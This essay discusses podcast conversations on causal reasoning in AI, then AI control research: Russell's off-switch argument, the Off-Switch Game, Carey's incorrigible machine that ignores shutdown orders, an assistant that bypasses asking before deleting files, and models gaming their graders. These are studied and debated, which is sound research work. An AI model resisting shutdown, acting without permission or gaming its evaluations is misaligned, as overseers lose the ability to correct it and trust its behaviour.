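Pearl started from the fact that equations have no direction. F = ma and a = F/m are the same equation, and an equation linking a barometer's reading to the air pressure can be solved for either one. A robot that knew only that equation might try to prevent rain by moving the barometer's needle. Pearl wants robots to think about causes as people do, so he uses diagrams with arrows, an idea he credits to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Each circle in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow runs from A to B if B "listens to" A, so the arrow runs from the air pressure to the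 barometer. The order of events is not enough to settle the direction, because a rooster crows before sunrise but doesn't cause it.

With a diagram like this, a program can answer questions at three levels. Pearl's example for the higher two was an aspirin:

| Level | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing one thing suggest about another? | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches afterwards? |
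| Action | What will happen if I do this? | If I take an aspirin now, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if I had acted differently? | I took an aspirin and my headache went. Would it have gone anyway? |

Carroll wondered why the last two levels were separate, since both seem to be about what would happen if somebody did something. Pearl answered that a question about future action contradicts nothing that has happened, while a counterfactual is about undoing a past event. A randomised experiment can show whether aspirin works in general, but not whether it cured one particular headache. Pearl put "99% of machine learning" on the lowest level because it only finds associations in data.

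### Turning on the sprinkler

Pearl's do-operator, written "do", marks the difference between seeing something and making it happen. His example was a garden sprinkler on an automatic controller. Say that half of all days are dry, and that the controller runs the sprinkler on 80% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. Over many days, the sprinkler is on and the weather dry 40% of the time, and it is on in wet weather 5% of the time. Somebody who sees it running can therefore work out that

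P(dry | on) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose that person walks over and turns it on. The sprinkler no longer listens to the weather, only to the person's "muscle", as Pearl put it. On the diagram, the do-operator deletes the arrow from the weather to the sprinkler and sets the sprinkler to "on". The weather is unaffected, so

P(dry | do(on)) = P(dry) = 0.50.

The 89% comes from the data alone, but the 50% also depends on the direction of the arrow. In an imaginary world where the arrow runs the other way, the sprinkler affects the weather. The sprinkler is on 45% of the time, and when it is on, the day has an 89% chance of being dry. With suitable odds for the days when it is off, this world produces the same records as the real one, but turning the sprinkler on by hand makes a dry day 89% likely. A program could not work out which world it was in from the records alone, however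 many it had.

When Carroll said that deep learning researchers would let the computer find all the patterns for itself, Pearl replied, "No, for that we have a theorem, it's impossible." The theorem is that nobody can move from one level of causal reasoning to the next without some information or assumption from the higher level. Pearl thought it almost unfair to fight the machine learning industry with mathematics on his side.

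A program can get the missing information from an experiment, such as turning the sprinkler on at random, or from people who already know something about the world. Tobacco companies' defenders once argued that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer, and researchers could not ethically test this by forcing people to smoke. But they could calculate how strong the gene's effect would have to be. Pearl said it would have to make people about eight times more likely to smoke, which researchers could rule out as implausible using knowledge from outside the data.

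Pearl told Carroll that the arrows come "completely" from human judgement, though billions of years of evolution have shaped that judgement. A machine might in principle repeat the evolution from amoeba to Einstein, but he saw no reason to make it do so when people could give it what they already know. Babies add to their knowledge by experimenting, as when they play with toys in the crib until they find out what makes the noise. Pearl had no equivalent of his theorem for language or vision, and he admitted that he had neglected objects and their properties, which took up much of Marcus's attention.

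### Learning causes from books

A year later Pearl changed his mind about what the theorem meant for language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI was still on the lowest level, as the two had written in *The Book of Why*. Pearl said it was not. He said he had overlooked that text can contain causal information, so a program can learn facts about actions and counterfactuals by reading what people have written about them.

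Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? ChatGPT began by warning that it is dangerous to shoot people, but after some prompting it answered that the other rifleman would have killed him anyway, which Pearl called an "A+ answer". Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that it would need prompting from scratch on a puzzle about vaccination with the same structure.

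This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to a machine that has only records of what happened, like the log of the sprinkler. A language model has also read explanations of how sprinklers work. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model answers correctly only by reciting causal facts stated in its training text, and their tests gave this some support.

Pearl was saying much the same in January 2026. He told Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that language models summarise "world models" written by people and don't discover their own. For example, a model reads what doctors have concluded from hospital data, but could not reach those conclusions from the data by itself. He did not think that more data and bigger models would overcome this barrier. But the barrier applies only to a machine that just observes, and many current models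 also act. An AI agent that changes a line of code and runs the program to see what happens is doing an experiment. Pearl had already conceded to Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, which trains machines on the results of their own actions, reaches "level one and three-fourths". He thought it fell short of the second level because such a machine could not predict the effect of an action it had never tried, or of two actions together.

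Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was trained. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sees the sprinkler running and will bet on dry weather only if the chance is above 70%. It should bet if the controller is in charge, but not if somebody always turns the sprinkler on by hand. If somebody turns it on by hand on a random fraction of days, and that fraction slowly rises, an agent that understands the set-up will stop betting at about 30%. An agent with the arrow backwards would never stop. The point where the choice changes therefore reveals both the direction of the arrow and the probabilities, and the proof uses many such points to recover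 the whole diagram. If the agent is good but not perfect, the recovered diagram is approximate.

This partly vindicates Pearl, since it means that coping with change requires causal knowledge. It also removes a reason for doubting that neural networks can have such knowledge. If a network adapts well enough, it must have learned the causes, even if nobody gave it a causal diagram. The condition is demanding, because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and the theorem does not establish that any existing language model meets it. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), suggests that there may be a ladder for agents too, with different abilities requiring different amounts of causal knowledge.

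### Carroll's skillet

Carroll sided with his guests in *AI Thinks Different* (27 November 2023), where his main argument was that large language models do not model the world. Developers train them to produce plausible sentences, and he said it would be remarkable if they had come up with a model of the world to do so. He saw no evidence that they had, and he described several tests of his own.

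He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast-iron skillet that he had used yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. Its answer warned of severe burns, apparently without taking the word "yesterday" into account. He asked GPT-4 whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime as the numbers get larger. The product of two whole numbers greater than one is never prime, but GPT-4's answer was that the chance was small and got smaller. His favourite test was chess on a board whose opposite edges join up. White wins at once, because the two kings start next to each other across the edge and White moves first. GPT-4 wrote several paragraphs about strategy without reaching an answer.

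The mistakes were real, but they are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. They show that the models of 2023 failed to use a model of the world on those questions, but they could still have had a patchy one. Carroll also said that AlphaGo, unlike human players, runs through a billion combinations with no overall feeling for who is ahead, but one of AlphaGo's networks existed to judge who was ahead. He concluded from the prime-number answer that GPT-4 had no idea what a prime is, although the same answer included the correct statement that the product of two integers greater than one cannot be prime.

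There was already evidence against his main argument, too. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which a small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. Othello is a very small world, but the network had been trained only to predict the next move.

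Carroll had said in the episode that he was not an expert and was willing to change his mind. He also saw no obstacle in principle to a machine that thinks like a person. His other main point was that language models have no feelings or motivations, because they did not evolve as bodies that must keep themselves in balance to survive. His listeners have kept raising such questions. In Mindscape's *AMA* (2026) for August, one noted that Carroll had often argued that language models are not conscious, and asked whether they might at least have access consciousness, which means roughly that information inside them is available for reasoning and report. A week later Mindscape released an interview with Chandra Sripada titled *How LLMs and Humans are Cognitive Cousins*, which could be read as a reply to Carroll's own title.

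## Did the guests fear losing control of AI, and what did Stuart Russell propose?

Of the four guests, only Russell made the loss of control over AI his main subject. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, released on 27 April 2020, he argued that researchers had been building AI on a mistaken plan since the field began. Mitchell and Marcus thought the danger was remote and worried more about what people were already doing with AI.

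### King Midas and the carbon dioxide problem

Russell calls the mistaken plan the standard model of AI. People supply an objective, such as winning at Go or making money on the stock market, and the machine finds a way to achieve it. This is safe only if people specify the objective perfectly, and they are bad at that. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food did too.

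People leave a lot out when they give each other instructions. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport does not mean "at all costs". If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, the driver knows not to make a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the flight has left.

Suppose people ask a very capable machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Human economic activity produces the gas, so the simplest solution is to get rid of the humans. The programmers then add a rule against killing anybody. The machine instead spends decades persuading people on social media that it is immoral to have children, and humanity dies out. Another rule could forbid that plan, but other bad plans would remain because each rule covers only a plan that people have already thought of.

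Carroll asked what such a machine would look like. Russell suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as a profit-maximising algorithm that has replaceable human parts and neglects side effects. Carroll said this was closer to stupidity than to superintelligence, since the industry has no self-awareness. But Russell's argument applies to any system that is very good at a job people have specified badly, whether or not it is self-aware.

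People often reply that they could just switch the machine off. Russell compared this to planning to beat AlphaGo by playing a better move. A machine usually can't achieve its objective if somebody switches it off, so a capable one will take steps to prevent that. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he said. The machine doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because staying on helps with almost any fixed objective.

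### Half a dozen breakthroughs

Russell did not think any machine of 2020 could do this. He estimated that human-level AI needed about half a dozen major breakthroughs. He expected seriously risky AI nearer the end of the century, though he said most AI researchers expected it around the middle. He still wanted work on the problem to start immediately, as it would if astronomers found an asteroid likely to hit the Earth in 60 or 70 years.

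He described in detail one of the missing breakthroughs, a machine that could form its own hierarchy of actions. AlphaGo could look about 50 moves ahead, but a robot that looked 50 muscle commands ahead would see only a tenth of a second into the future. Doing a PhD takes about a trillion such commands. People manage it by planning in large units, such as writing a chapter, which they break down into paragraphs, words and finally keystrokes. Programs could already plan a month of work in a factory, with some 600 million operations, but only if people supplied the hierarchy.

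Russell added that people inherit most of these units from their culture rather than inventing them, which is how everybody knows what it means to email someone. This gap has closed faster than he expected, perhaps because language models have absorbed the same actions from text. AI agents can now break a software project into steps and work through them for hours.

### When does it pay to ask?

Derek Leben had wanted programmers to choose an ethical rule for the machine, but Russell wanted the machine to learn what people want. Its only objective would be to bring about the future that people prefer, and it would start out uncertain what that is. If someone shouted at it to stop while it was carrying out a plan, it would treat the shouting as evidence that the plan is bad, whereas a standard machine would treat it as noise.

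The formal version is an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine has only a probability for each possible θ, which it revises as it watches what the person does. Russell and his colleagues had solved such games in tiny simulated worlds. In some of the solutions the simulated human led the robot around a pit to teach it not to fall in, and in others the robot asked for permission. Nobody had programmed either behaviour.

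*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reduced the problem to one decision. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. For example, the action might be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| What the machine does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
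|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is best because the person stops the bad action and allows the good one. Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The general formula in *The Off-Switch Game* puts the advantage of deferring at 4 − 10e in this case, which gives the same threshold.

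The machine defers only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it would ignore anyone who made mistakes more than 5% of the time. Sometimes that is the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

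Russell said on the podcast that it is rational for such a machine to let itself be switched off, but he did not mention that this depends on how well people judge its plans. The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which supports his claim. But people may be worst at judging the plans of a machine much more capable than they are, and those could be the plans with the most at stake. The designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The paper also assumes that the machine can learn what the person wants only from their decision about the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

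### Would the machine stop listening?

Carroll asked whether these machines would become more certain about what people want over time, and so "old and crotchety". Russell said that in a sense they would, but he doubted they would ever come close to certainty. For example, nobody has changed the colour of the sky, so nobody knows how people would react. People are also unsure of their own preferences. Russell had never tried durian, a smelly fruit that some people love and others cannot stand, so he did not know whether he would enjoy a future with a lot of it.

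Russell also argued mathematically that a machine that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability becomes certain only when it is right, provided it starts by giving some chance to every set of preferences a person might have. It would then stop asking because it knew what the person wanted, like P. G. Wodehouse's butler Jeeves. Russell admitted that this starting condition was "a tall order".

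Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already worked out what can happen when the condition fails. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.) In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can add.

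If a fixed rule makes the machine obey shutdown orders, the person can get an average of 0.9 instead. But a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the rule applies if it can. Carey therefore wanted researchers to look for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code rather than on the machine's whole model of human values being right. His example is a serious problem for Russell, who rejected the standard model because it relies on people to specify objectives perfectly. An assistance game requires less of programmers, who only have to include the right answer among the possibilities, but a mistake there can be just as disastrous.

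Real people's preferences are also inconsistent and change over time. Someone might prefer sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. Russell said no machine could satisfy that person, but it could at least make sure they got some pizza. Changing preferences are harder to handle. If a person wants one thing for tomorrow but will want another when tomorrow comes, the machine has to decide which preference to satisfy. Changing people's preferences might also be easier for the machine than satisfying them. Russell raised both problems himself but didn't solve them. He said the gap between real people and the consistent people in his model was probably the hardest conceptual part of his research programme.

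Carroll then asked whether a superintelligent machine might edit its own motives. Russell answered that programmers can prove a piece of software will never overwrite part of itself. But they would also have to prove that it will never persuade a person to overwrite that part, which is much harder.

### Deleting files without asking

Private information causes trouble even if the machine has no faults and the person always makes the best choice given what they know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again with Russell, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

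| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user should say yes on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the overall average rises to 1.75. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because the user refuses it on version 1.0. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

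The user would approve of this policy, and the need for it disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it sees. But partial fixes can backfire, as Garber and colleagues found in cases where giving the user more information makes the best assistant defer less. A deeper problem is that someone watching an assistant act without permission may be unable to tell whether it is a good assistant with private information or a faulty one.

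### From Minecraft to chatbots

Researchers had tried assistance games only in very simple settings, usually with no more than about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the idea up to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant's neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the player will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next move. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

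With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. These are good results for Russell, who was one of the researchers, but they measure helpfulness and don't show whether a more capable assistant would let people switch it off.

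Companies train chatbots differently. They first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, to train it to produce answers that people would rate highly. They also reward reasoning models for correct final answers.

RLHF shares Russell's idea that machines should learn from people what they want. But it treats a score based on people's ratings as the objective, as in the standard model. In an assistance game, a rating would only be evidence about what the person wants. When an answer fools the person rating it, RLHF rewards that answer, while an assistance game counts it as a failure because the person did not get what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rating answers one at a time discourages a model from asking questions.

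There is some evidence for this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary language-model agents generally asked for less clarification when they were set to reason more. The paper's own program treats the conversation as an assistance game. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected benefit outweighs the bother to the user. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. The users were simulated, but the result suggests that developers could add part of Russell's proposal to existing models without retraining them.

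### What worried Mitchell and Marcus

When Carroll asked Mitchell about superintelligent AI taking over the world, she called it "the least of my worries right now". She wasn't sure superintelligence was possible, since nobody has a good definition of intelligence and animals' abilities are specific to the way they live. She was more worried about fake media, surveillance, and companies using AI systems that weren't ready. Banks and governments already used algorithms to help decide who got a loan or food stamps. Commercial face-recognition systems made more mistakes on African Americans because they had learned from photographs that mostly showed white men. Attempts to remove such biases had limited success, and removing too much bias made the systems less accurate. She feared that in 50 years people might live in a complete surveillance state.

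Russell shared some of these concerns. He thought the algorithms that choose what people see on social media were already doing serious harm, despite being "really, really, really stupid". But he told Carroll that Mitchell and the psychologist Steven Pinker believed a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good to humans by its nature. He saw no reason why such a machine should favour humans over Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous.

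Mitchell said nothing like that to Carroll. Russell's account was closer to what she had written for The New York Times in response to his book. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) discussed his carbon dioxide example and argued that a machine so lacking in common sense would not be generally intelligent. She wrote that a generally intelligent machine's goals would develop in human society, and that "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how it pursued them. That gives a reason the machine would care about humans and not krill. Her claim is also weaker than the one Russell attributed to her, since people have common sense and values and still do one another a great deal of harm.

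Language models partly support her view. They learn from human writing, and a current one can easily explain why people who want less carbon dioxide don't want everyone dead. But a machine can correctly identify what people want without acting on it, so Russell's worry remains.

Marcus had a similar example in his book, a cartoon robot that is told to put away everything in the living room and saws up the couch. He blamed the robot's poor understanding of the world, while Russell would blame the instruction. When Carroll asked him about existential risk in 2022, Marcus said that robots had no motive to take over and were "frankly dumb right now". He thought it could become an issue on a 100-year scale and was glad that a few people were thinking about it. Like Mitchell, he worried more about misuse of current AI, such as a recent case in which somebody went to jail because a system made a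 mistake.

But Marcus also said that nobody knew how to program human values into a machine. A network can learn to recognise dogs from pictures, but it will not learn what harm is that way. He also wanted machines to become much smarter than people before anyone put them in charge of important things. Together, these views make the problem sound more urgent than he suggested. Pearl was more hopeful. He had argued at the end of *The Book of Why* that machines could learn to tell good from evil, partly by considering what would have happened if they had acted differently.

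### Timelines then and now

Mitchell wrote in 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Marcus thought in 2022 that it might be 20 years away, or 50. Russell now speaks far more urgently than he did in 2020. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In June 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of the extinction of humanity", 2026).

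Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, has long warned of an AI takeover. One concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. This is an example of Russell's Midas problem, with the score as the badly chosen goal.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because people had to reorganise their work around it. They expect people to keep control of AI with the methods they use for other dangerous technologies, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also doubt that Russell's climate machine would get the chance to do harm. A system has to work reliably on less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones, and a system that took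 orders so literally would fail at the less important ones.

That is a good answer to the carbon dioxide example but a weaker one to Christiano. A model that has learned to game its grading may do well on the small jobs by detecting what the graders are looking for. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on, and they do not want safety to depend on the model's good behaviour alone. Their case therefore depends on companies limiting what AI systems can do until the systems have earned trust, even when competitors are moving faster.
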